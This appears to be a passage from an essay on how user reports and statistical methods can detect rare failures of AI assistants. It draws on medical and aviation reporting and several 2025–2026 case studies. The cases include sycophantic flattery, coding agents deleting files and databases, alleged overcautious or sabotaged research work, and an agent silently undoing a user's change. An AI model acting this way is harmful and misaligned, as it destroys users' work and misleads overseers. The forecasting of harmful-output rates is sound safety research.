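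Failures are often not independent, because the same people keep running into them. Suppose the failure affects only the one user in 10,000 who has an unusual email program, and occurs in a tenth of that user's conversations. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, and the expected number of failures in the panel is still eight. But the panel has a 37 per cent chance of including no such user, so the chance of getting any report falls from 98 to 63 per cent, even if half of the failures are reported. Recruiting people in unusual situations would help more here than extending the study by a month.

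An open reporting channel covers far more conversations than a panel. If an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 happens 1,000 times a day. If users report one in a thousand of those failures, about one report arrives each day. Analysts then have to find that report among thousands of others, and they may never reach it if they stop reading at saturation.

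### Difficult prompts and forecasts

The comparison so far understates what testing can find, because good testers don't use ordinary prompts. Benchmark writers and red teams (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) look for situations in which failure is likely. If the assistant exposes private information in one of every 100 requests that involve a shared mailbox, testers who suspect shared mailboxes and try 300 such requests have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

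Testers can also learn from prompts that haven't yet caused a failure. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's "elicitation probability" and find that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so testers can extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one.

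In an invented example, the tenth-worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^8, and the worst has 1 in 10^4. Going from the top 1 per cent of prompts to the top 0.1 per cent, a tenfold step in rarity, halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 1 in 10^2, and the worst of 100,000 will trigger the behaviour one time in ten. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest values, so it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

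In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent did. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical model did so in 72 per cent.

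This does answer the benchmark's 5 per cent, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. It separates a failure the panel would see eight times from one it would probably see once or not at all. The experiments also extrapolated by no more than a factor of 1,000 and assumed that people would send the same kinds of prompt after release as the testers had sent before it. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because computing that takes much less work than generating and judging thousands of answers.

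Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of cost in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most predictable answer, and with 74 per cent at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. An automatic judge scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag 63 per cent of the requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's low figure suggests that such mistakes don't explain most of the rise for Llama, unless Llama's refusals were harder to classify.

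Angell and colleagues avoid generating so many answers by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered model. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was a thousandth as likely to produce each of them. The estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, which most researchers outside the developer lack.

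The estimates that took less computation also showed that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent in the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed to trick the model. A benchmark that includes only one wording could easily miss failures that some users will encounter by accident.

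Researchers are extending these methods to rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For instance, six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give an overall chance of one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts tools from statistical physics and computational chemistry. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, so they are only indirect evidence about safety failures.

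All of these methods need a behaviour that somebody has already described and a way to recognise it automatically. User reports are therefore probably most valuable for finding behaviours that forecasting can then measure. Angell and colleagues tested harmful requests and leading questions, and left realistic everyday prompts to future work. Nobody could have forecast the caterer's half-sent batch of emails without first thinking of it. Once she has reported it, the developer can write a few hundred similar requests and estimate how often it happens, without waiting for more customers to lose orders.

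### When nobody reports anything

A developer who receives no reports of a failure can use the rule of three to estimate how common it could still be. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The rule follows from the formula above, because if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no events would be about 5 per cent.

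A benchmark of 5,000 prompts without a failure therefore leaves room for a rate of up to one in 1,667. A silent panel seems much more reassuring, since 3/800,000 is about one in 267,000. But that is a limit on reports. To get a limit on failures, the researchers have to divide by the reporting fraction:

| Reporting fraction | Highest failure rate compatible with no reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 267,000 |
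| 50% | 1 in 133,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 1,300 |

If users report fewer than about 0.6 per cent of these failures, 800,000 conversations without a report are weaker evidence than 5,000 well-scored prompts. If the reporting fraction is unknown, the absence of reports puts no upper limit on the failure rate, because the fraction may be zero for a failure that users can't see. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime. If 99 per cent of a city's residents truthfully say that they have had no burglary, burglary is rare there, but the same answer from only 10 per cent shows little about how common it is.

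*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study reports no side effects, reviewers ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The first question corresponds to r in the formula, and the second to N. Developers usually know N and publish it, but a claim such as "no reports in 50 million conversations" means little without evidence about r.

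According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to state how frequent a side effect is. When a side effect did not appear in the trials and was found only after approval, companies instead apply the rule of three to the trial data. This can exaggerate the frequency. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the effect, the rule gives a frequency of up to one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million.

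### How much goes unreported in older fields

There are no good measurements of the reporting fraction for AI assistants, but researchers have studied reporting fractions in medicine and aviation for decades. They usually search thoroughly for events, then check how many had been reported.

Hazell and Shakir's review, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), combined 37 studies from 12 countries. A median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported, with the middle half of the studies ranging from 82 to 98 per cent. For serious reactions, the median was 80 per cent in general practice and 95 per cent in hospitals. In 19 studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions they cause, the median was 85 per cent.

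Even obvious emergencies can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. Only 4 per cent were reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions caused by drugs. The gap suggests that local habits can affect reporting more than the severity of the reaction does.

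Hospital incident reporting systems also miss most incidents. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) compared staff reports with the case notes for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. Together, the two sources revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54. Patients were harmed in 110 admissions, and the reporting system picked up only six of these. However, 21 incidents appeared only in the staff reports, so reading the notes could not fully replace them.

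Collecting reports from patients as well as staff does not necessarily help detect more failures. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) took 498 harmful events from 14 Dutch hospitals and searched for them in staff incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. They found 18, or 3.6 per cent. Staff and patients had filed 83 reports about people who had suffered such events, but most of the reports concerned something else. Patients or relatives may complain about a doctor's manner and never mention a wrong dose, and users of AI assistants could similarly report one problem and leave out another.

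The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in 2025 that hospitals had failed to capture 49 per cent of harm events, according to its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and a companion memo. The memo gives the 2012 figure as 86 per cent. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the status of another 16 per cent was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 46 per cent of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. A broader definition might have captured some of those cases even if staff were no more diligent, which is another reason to use a form that accepts near misses and explains what counts.

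Aviation has the most admired reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It was a response to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after the crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it. The system is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent of the regulator. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts.

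After 50 years of running its aviation incident reporting scheme, NASA still doesn't know what fraction of incidents are reported. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) cautions that the several thousand reports of altitude deviations it receives a year could be over half of all those that occur or "just a small fraction", so the counts are only a minimum. A narrower aviation scheme, which covers collisions with birds and other animals, does have an estimate. According to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), people reported 42 per cent of these collisions in 2004–08 and 47 per cent in 2009–13, after the regulator had promoted the scheme.

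The table applies these reporting fractions to the panel that meets a failure eight times. The right-hand column is an extrapolation to AI assistants.

| Events | Share reported | Chance of at least one report from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events in 14 Dutch hospitals | 3.6% | 25% |
| Life-threatening skin reactions in Canada | 4% | 27% |
| Side effects of drugs, median of 37 studies | 6% | 38% |
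| Serious reactions to particular drugs, median of 19 studies | 15% | 70% |
| Incidents in one English hospital | 17% | 74% |
| Wildlife strikes, 2009–13 | 47% | 98% |

The reporting rate for assistant failures could be higher or lower than this. A doctor has to suspect that a drug caused a symptom before reporting it, while the caterer knows which assistant claimed to have sent her emails. But doctors and pilots have professional reasons to report, and users have almost none. The invented recall test described earlier put the reporting fraction for serious failures at 60 per cent, which looks optimistic compared with these figures.

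Surveying people directly can also produce unreliable rates. NASA asked more than 25,000 pilots about safety events between 2001 and 2004, and Aviation Week's *NASA releases pilot survey data but questions its validity* describes much higher rates of near misses, runway incursions and engine failures. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that a later review concluded nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends. Anonymous surveys can count the same event twice, since two pilots on the same flight can each describe the same engine failure.

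### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug regulators don't know how many side effects go unreported, and they often don't know how many people took the drug. They can still notice that something is wrong by comparing reports about one drug with reports about others. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets out the standard method, which divides the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular condition by the same share for other drugs.

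The calculation works the same way for AI models. In this invented example, the reports concern exposure of private information:

| | Reports of exposed information | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Other models | 30 | 6,000 | 0.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 3 / 0.5, or 6. If Model A had twice as many users, the 12 and the 400 would both double and the ratio would stay the same. It would also stay the same if Model A's users were half as likely to report failures of any kind. The ratio changes only when this kind of failure makes up a larger or smaller share of the model's reports.

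Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. EMA, the European regulator, uses the same ratio in its database. One EMA study, described in the agency's catalogue, required three reports and a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 1. Model A would easily pass both tests, since its interval runs from 3.1 to 11.6 with the formula in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, and its chi-squared value is about 36.

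A signal is only a reason to investigate. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70 per cent were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 13 per cent probably came from the patients' illness, and 17 per cent needed further evaluation. With AI assistants, the user's task can produce signals in the same way as a patient's illness. A model that people use mainly for managing files will attract more reports of deleted files even if it is no more error-prone than other models.

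Publicity and duplicates can break the ratio in both directions, as these variations on the example show:

| What happens | Model A's reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 12 of 400 | 6 |
| Ten of the 12 reports turn out to describe the same leak | 3 of 391 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 people complain about a change in the model's tone | 12 of 2,400 | 1 |
| A news story about leaks prompts ten people to report old ones | from 2 of 390 to 12 of 400 | from 1 to 6 |

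The third row is the most worrying, because a wave of trivial complaints hides a serious problem that hasn't changed. The remedy is to remove duplicates, then calculate the ratio separately for each week and severity level. Even in aviation, it is hard to tell whether reports have increased because of publicity or danger. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes the New York Times on near misses in NASA's database, which had more than doubled in ten years, "though it is unclear" whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more.

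Two other weaknesses matter more for assistants than for drugs. If every model has the same fault at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and there is no signal. This could easily happen, because developers train their models in similar ways. The method also requires at least three reports, so somebody still has to read the first account of a new failure.

### Estimating what two sources both missed

Researchers with two separate sources can use capture–recapture to estimate how many failures are missing from both. The method comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked.

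The English hospital study supplies the numbers for an example, though Sari and colleagues' aim was to compare the two sources. The case notes revealed 303 incidents, staff reported 54, and 33 were in both. So the notes contained 33 of the 54 reported incidents, or 61 per cent. If they also contained 61 per cent of all incidents, the total was 303 / 0.61, or about 496:

estimated total = 303 × 54 / 33 ≈ 496

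On this estimate, 172 incidents were in neither source, and the reporting fraction was 11 per cent instead of 17.

The calculation assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that an incident recorded in one is no more or less likely to be recorded in the other. This assumption can easily fail in hospitals. A nurse who files a report may also write a fuller note, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If staff think that a note makes a report unnecessary, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

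Dr. SETI's Starship, a personal website, cites a US Office of Technology Assessment finding that about 18 per cent of the regulator's reports of near-collisions involving airliners also appeared in NASA's database. If pilots' reports to NASA were independent of their reports to the regulator, NASA would be receiving reports of about 18 per cent of all such events. But a pilot who has told the regulator might be more or less likely to tell NASA, so the true share could be higher or lower.

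For assistants, a capture-recapture estimate based on user reports and log signals such as repeated requests misses every failure that users don't notice, because both sources depend on their noticing. Suppose there are 400 failures and users notice 200. Of those 200, users report 40, the logs flag 100, and 20 are in both sources. The formula estimates the total as 40 × 100 / 20, or 200, which makes the reporting fraction look like 20 per cent when it is really 10.

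A random audit is a better second source because it doesn't depend on what users notice, but it works only for common failures. An audit of 3,000 conversations has about a 3 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000, so there will almost never be an overlap to count. For rare failures, researchers therefore have to use the reporting fraction of a more common failure that is about as easy to notice and as embarrassing to describe. For exposed private information, that might be an email the assistant sent to the wrong colleague. Researchers could also plant harmless failures in the conversations of consenting panel members and count how many they report. People who expect planted failures will probably watch more closely than usual, so the result would be an upper estimate.

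## Failures that users reported and tests had missed

In several cases from 2025 and 2026, users of AI assistants complained about a failure before the developer found it. These cases are better evidence than invented rates if the developer later confirmed the failure and its pre-release tests had missed it. Most of the best-documented cases don't involve rare, serious failures, so they can't show that user reports reveal them.

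### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and praised users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained and shared examples. In one, described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

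OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Automated evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it behaved. Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, but also included questions about suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but none of the checks measured sycophancy.

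A few staff testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the ratings were positive. Ratings had probably helped cause the problem too. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes favoured agreeable answers. These misleading clicks are a good reason to ask users to describe what happened.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI published no failure rate, but the update had gone out to all of ChatGPT's users, whom the company put at 500 million a week. The failure was therefore common, although its worst consequences may have been rare. OpenAI learned of it from general feedback, without collecting incidents in a structured way.

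### Degraded answers from Claude, in 2025 and again in 2026

In August 2025, some users noticed that Claude's answers had gotten worse. One blogger complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Anthropic eventually found three bugs in the systems that run the model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs and gives unusually precise figures for the first. From 5 August, that bug sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was distributed on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The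 second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the model drop the most likely next word.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small "canary" group. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

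User reports alerted Anthropic to the faults and then helped locate them. After seeing the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there too. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

Claude Code users had similar complaints the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

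| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent work |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 April | 20 April | Poorer code |

Anthropic's evaluations had shown that the first change slightly lowered intelligence. The company accepted this in exchange for speed, and users disagreed with that decision.

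The second change is a better example. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and found no loss of quality. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one that it had not run before the release showed a 3 per cent drop.

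Anthropic says that users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted "specific, reproducible examples" online enabled it to find and fix the problems. The engineering details make this believable, even though a company has reasons to flatter its customers after a bad month. Anthropic didn't say how many sessions the 2026 faults affected.

### Delusions and self-harm in long conversations

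During 2025, families, journalists and lawyers described people who had developed delusions or harmed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. That October, WIRED reported that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Seven alleged severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. In one, a mother in Utah said ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

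Someone who believes a delusion is unlikely to report the chatbot for agreeing with it, so the report form has to accept complaints from relatives, such as the mother's.

When a person becomes unwell after using a chatbot, the cause is much harder to establish than the cause of a server fault. A transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged a false belief, but not that the person would have stayed well without that encouragement.

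OpenAI already tested its models' answers about suicide and self-harm. It had also studied emotional reliance on chatbots, but by May 2025 it had not made that research part of its release checks. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI therefore knew that its tests had a gap, and outside reports showed how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that on 2 September the company announced it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer.

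OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of trouble and reported results from new tests, each containing more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
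| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

The second column counts people who showed these signs, whether or not ChatGPT answered them well. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is roughly 560,000 people a week. The regulator's seven complaints in two and a half years are very few by comparison. Nobody can calculate a reporting fraction from these two figures, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT made matters worse.

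OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 27 per cent doesn't mean that the August model failed three-quarters of the people in crisis. Still, the model had passed the company's release checks, and it did very badly once somebody tested it on this subject.

The rise to 92 per cent probably exaggerates the improvement for users, because OpenAI used the same detailed definitions of good and bad answers to train the model and to track its performance. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65 per cent in real conversations about mental health. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers, depending on the subject.

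OpenAI also built a test from long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on it. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the tests for all future models. It has since worked on recognising patterns of risk that only become visible across several conversations.

### Coding agents that deleted users' files

In July 2026, several developers said that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had destroyed their data while working as a coding agent. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one developer who lost the contents of a live database and another, Matt Shumer, who lost almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer had given the agent full access to the computer. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a secondary agent reviewing the work during a clean-up reportedly ran a command that deleted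 his home folder.

On 16 July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirmed "a handful" of such cases and explained how they usually happened (quoted in Willison, 2026). The user had turned on full access and turned off the protections that limit what the agent can touch. The agent then tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal files. It later deleted the real home folder instead of the temporary one.

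The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considered the deletions extremely rare, but gives no rate. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a rare, serious failure that users reported and a developer confirmed.

However, OpenAI had already warned of the general danger, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage dated 12 July. In July 2025, the head of the coding service Replit also confirmed that its agent had deleted data from a customer's live database, and announced that the company had separated test databases from live ones, according to Fortune (2025). The risk that agents delete data was therefore already known, but the users of 2026 revealed a particular way in which it happens, which an engineer needs to know to prevent it.

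A report from 7 March 2026 may have been an earlier clue. A user in Australia reported on OpenAI's forum that the company's coding program had emptied a project folder, the desktop and other folders on a Windows computer. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) is a good example of a report in some respects, because it gives the time, model, operating system and access setting. The model was GPT-5.4, and nobody has established that the cause was the same as in July. With a collection sorted by behaviour, an analyst could at least have compared the March and July reports.

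Public bug trackers already collect some of these details. The form for *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, in which lasertiger described losing more than $10,000, began with fields for the program's version, the subscription, the model and the platform. These fields help a programmer reproduce a fault, but they fall far short of a critical incident study.

Other accounts from 2026 are harder to use. In April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026) adds that the company eventually recovered the data, and warns that part of the account came from the agent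 itself. The agent had found an access key that was more powerful than its owners realised, and Tom's Hardware also blames the cloud provider, whose system erased the backups along with the database. A test of the model alone would have missed the problems with the key and the backups.

### Two unsettled cases from November 2026

Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026, and its employees soon wrote internal posts reporting strange messages. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a man who used Muse for fishing weather and tides. Muse added the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the accounts belonged to someone else.

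If he was right, it was a serious breach of privacy. But Muse had made up information about purchases, so it could have made up the balances too. His report would read the same either way, and only Meta's records could show whether he was right.

A second employee's report was easier to explain. Muse had reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones.

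The second case is a dispute about motive. On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a developer, wrote that Claude would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people used it for machine-learning research. Others agreed, and many thought Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors. Anthropic's spokesman, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has set itself during a long task (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

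The users had reason to be suspicious, because in June Anthropic had released a model with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at certain tasks, and then apologised. Arbus also said that the company had limited some of its newest model's AI research skills during training. Claude may therefore have done worse work, as users reported, but for a different reason than they suspected.

The founder of a dating company complained that Claude had agreed to add a rule about race to his product, then removed it without telling him. Whatever the merits of the rule, an unreported change to a user's work is a failure, and a coder could classify it from the transcript without deciding whether anyone intended it.

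### Where the tests fell short of real use

| Case | What real use added | How common the failure was | Time until the developer confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Emotional and personal conversations, with effects that ratings didn't capture | The update reached all users; no failure rate published | 2 days after full release |
| Claude server bugs | Live traffic across several kinds of hardware | 0.8–16% of Sonnet 4 requests for the first bug | About 4 weeks |
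| Claude Code's lost reasoning | The public version of the program, in sessions left idle | Not published | About 2 weeks |
| Delusions and self-harm | Vulnerable users and long conversations | 0.07–0.15% of weekly users showed signs; failure rate unknown | Months |
| GPT-5.6 deletions | Full access to a computer with irreplaceable files | "A handful" of cases | Days |

In most of these cases, the developers had tested the model, or a change to it, under simpler conditions than the ones in which people used it. A benchmark normally starts with a fresh conversation, runs on a working server and ends when the model has answered. It involves no real files that could be lost and no user whose delusion could grow over three weeks.

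But developers could have tested for nearly all of these failures. For example, it is easy to write a test that leaves a session idle for an hour and then resumes it. OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process after the rollback, and Anthropic began running quality checks on its live systems. The cases show only that the developers' tests missed these failures, not that no test could have found them. User reports helped because they described situations that developers had not thought to test or had put off testing.

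The delay depended on how distinctive the failure was. An empty home folder was easy to recognize as a failure. The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days and produced the same symptom for all of them. Anthropic's bugs affected different models and platforms at different times, so reports contradicted each other and the early ones looked like normal variation.

Suppose users complain about one normal answer in 1,000 and one degraded answer in 100. If a bug affects 0.8 per cent of answers, total complaints rise by only 7 per cent, an increase that a busy week could easily cause. If it affects 16 per cent, they rise by 144 per cent.

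Sorting the complaints by symptom, model and date would make small bugs easier to see. Users rarely complain about Thai characters in English answers, so ten such reports would stand out immediately. Structured reports would therefore probably have shortened the delay in 2025, although no one has tested this.

A consultant quoted in LeadDev noted that Anthropic's 2026 explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first of the three changes. That is how long the public waited for an explanation, not how long Anthropic took to diagnose the problems. Three weeks after the first change, Anthropic shipped the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, and it fixed the bug 15 days later.

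### What the cases can support

These cases show that users can report failures before developers discover them, and that specific reports can help engineers find the cause. The evidence is strong for common failures, such as the flattery and the degraded answers, because the developers confirmed them in detail. For rare, serious failures, the evidence comes mainly from the deleted files, a danger OpenAI had warned about, and from the mental health cases, whose cause is disputed.

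All the cases were also identified in hindsight, because developers write post-mortems about complaints that turn out to be right, not about waves of complaints that lead nowhere. Without a count of the latter, we cannot tell what share of complaints deserve an investigation. The main evidence about the developers' tests also comes from the developers' own accounts.

Developers, rather than users, reveal some failures. In 2026, developers disclosed that models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, where no ordinary user could have seen it. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers further disclosures by OpenAI.

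None of these cases tests the critical incident technique, because the reports came from social media posts, regulatory complaints, lawsuits, bug reports and clicks on a feedback button. Structured collection might have found the same failures sooner, or found others that nobody noticed. It might also have added nothing to what customers were already posting.

### A trial that could settle the question

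A fair trial would have to begin before anyone knew what the failures were. Before releasing a new model, the developer would give an independent organisation a complete list of its tests, their results and the risks it already knew about. The organisation would date and seal the list, then open it later to settle whether the tests had missed a failure and whether the developer had expected it.

The researchers would then divide consenting users at random into two groups. Both would have the usual feedback button, and one would also get the incident form, half an hour of practice and a weekly reminder. Relatives could report on a user's behalf if the user had agreed to this in advance. Developers already divide users at random for A/B tests, so random assignment would require little new infrastructure. Participants could come from OpenAI's planned opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers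 comment on a model before release, but volunteers who enjoy testing may notice more than other people.

The trial also needs a comparison group. If the form takes 2,000 hours of analysts' time, a team of testers should get the same amount of time to look for new failures without seeing any user reports. Otherwise, any additional failures found could be due to the extra work rather than the form.

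If each group had 12,500 people who each had 20 conversations a week, it would have 3 million conversations in 12 weeks. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, if users report a tenth of the occurrences, the earlier formula gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one report from a group.

Software could screen the conversations too, but people would have to check what it flagged. OpenAI points out that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 100 conversations in a million contained a serious failure, and the software classified 99 per cent of both the serious and the harmless conversations correctly, it would flag 99 serious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

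For each suspected failure, three judges who don't know its source would decide whether it is real, serious and absent from the sealed list. One judge isn't enough, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers. The main result would be the number of distinct failures that meet all three criteria and the date each group first reported them. The researchers should also publish the number of false alarms and hours of work for each confirmed failure.

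Researchers could check whether the form group was reporting the failures it encountered by planting a harmless fault for a few consenting participants, as suggested earlier for a panel. For example, the model might lose access to its earlier reasoning after an hour's break.

Reports of immediate danger would have to go to the developer the same day. If a quick repair kept the other group from ever meeting the failure, it would exaggerate the first group's lead. This bias is acceptable, and the researchers can reduce it by checking whether the slower group had already sent in a vaguer complaint about the same failure.

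One release would almost certainly produce too few serious new failures to compare the two groups. Suppose the form group finds 60 per cent of such failures and the button group 30 per cent. With ten failures, the counts would be six and three, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 40, they would be 24 and 12, which would happen by chance only rarely. Reaching 40 would probably require several developers and a year or two of releases.

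Developers could also use the result to decide how to spend their money. If the form group and the button group found mostly the same failures, developers could keep the button and hire people to read the comments. If the form group found more failures than either the button group or the testers, the form would be worth its cost. If the testers found most of the failures before any user did, the money for the form would be better spent on testing.

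## How user reports compare with AI incident databases

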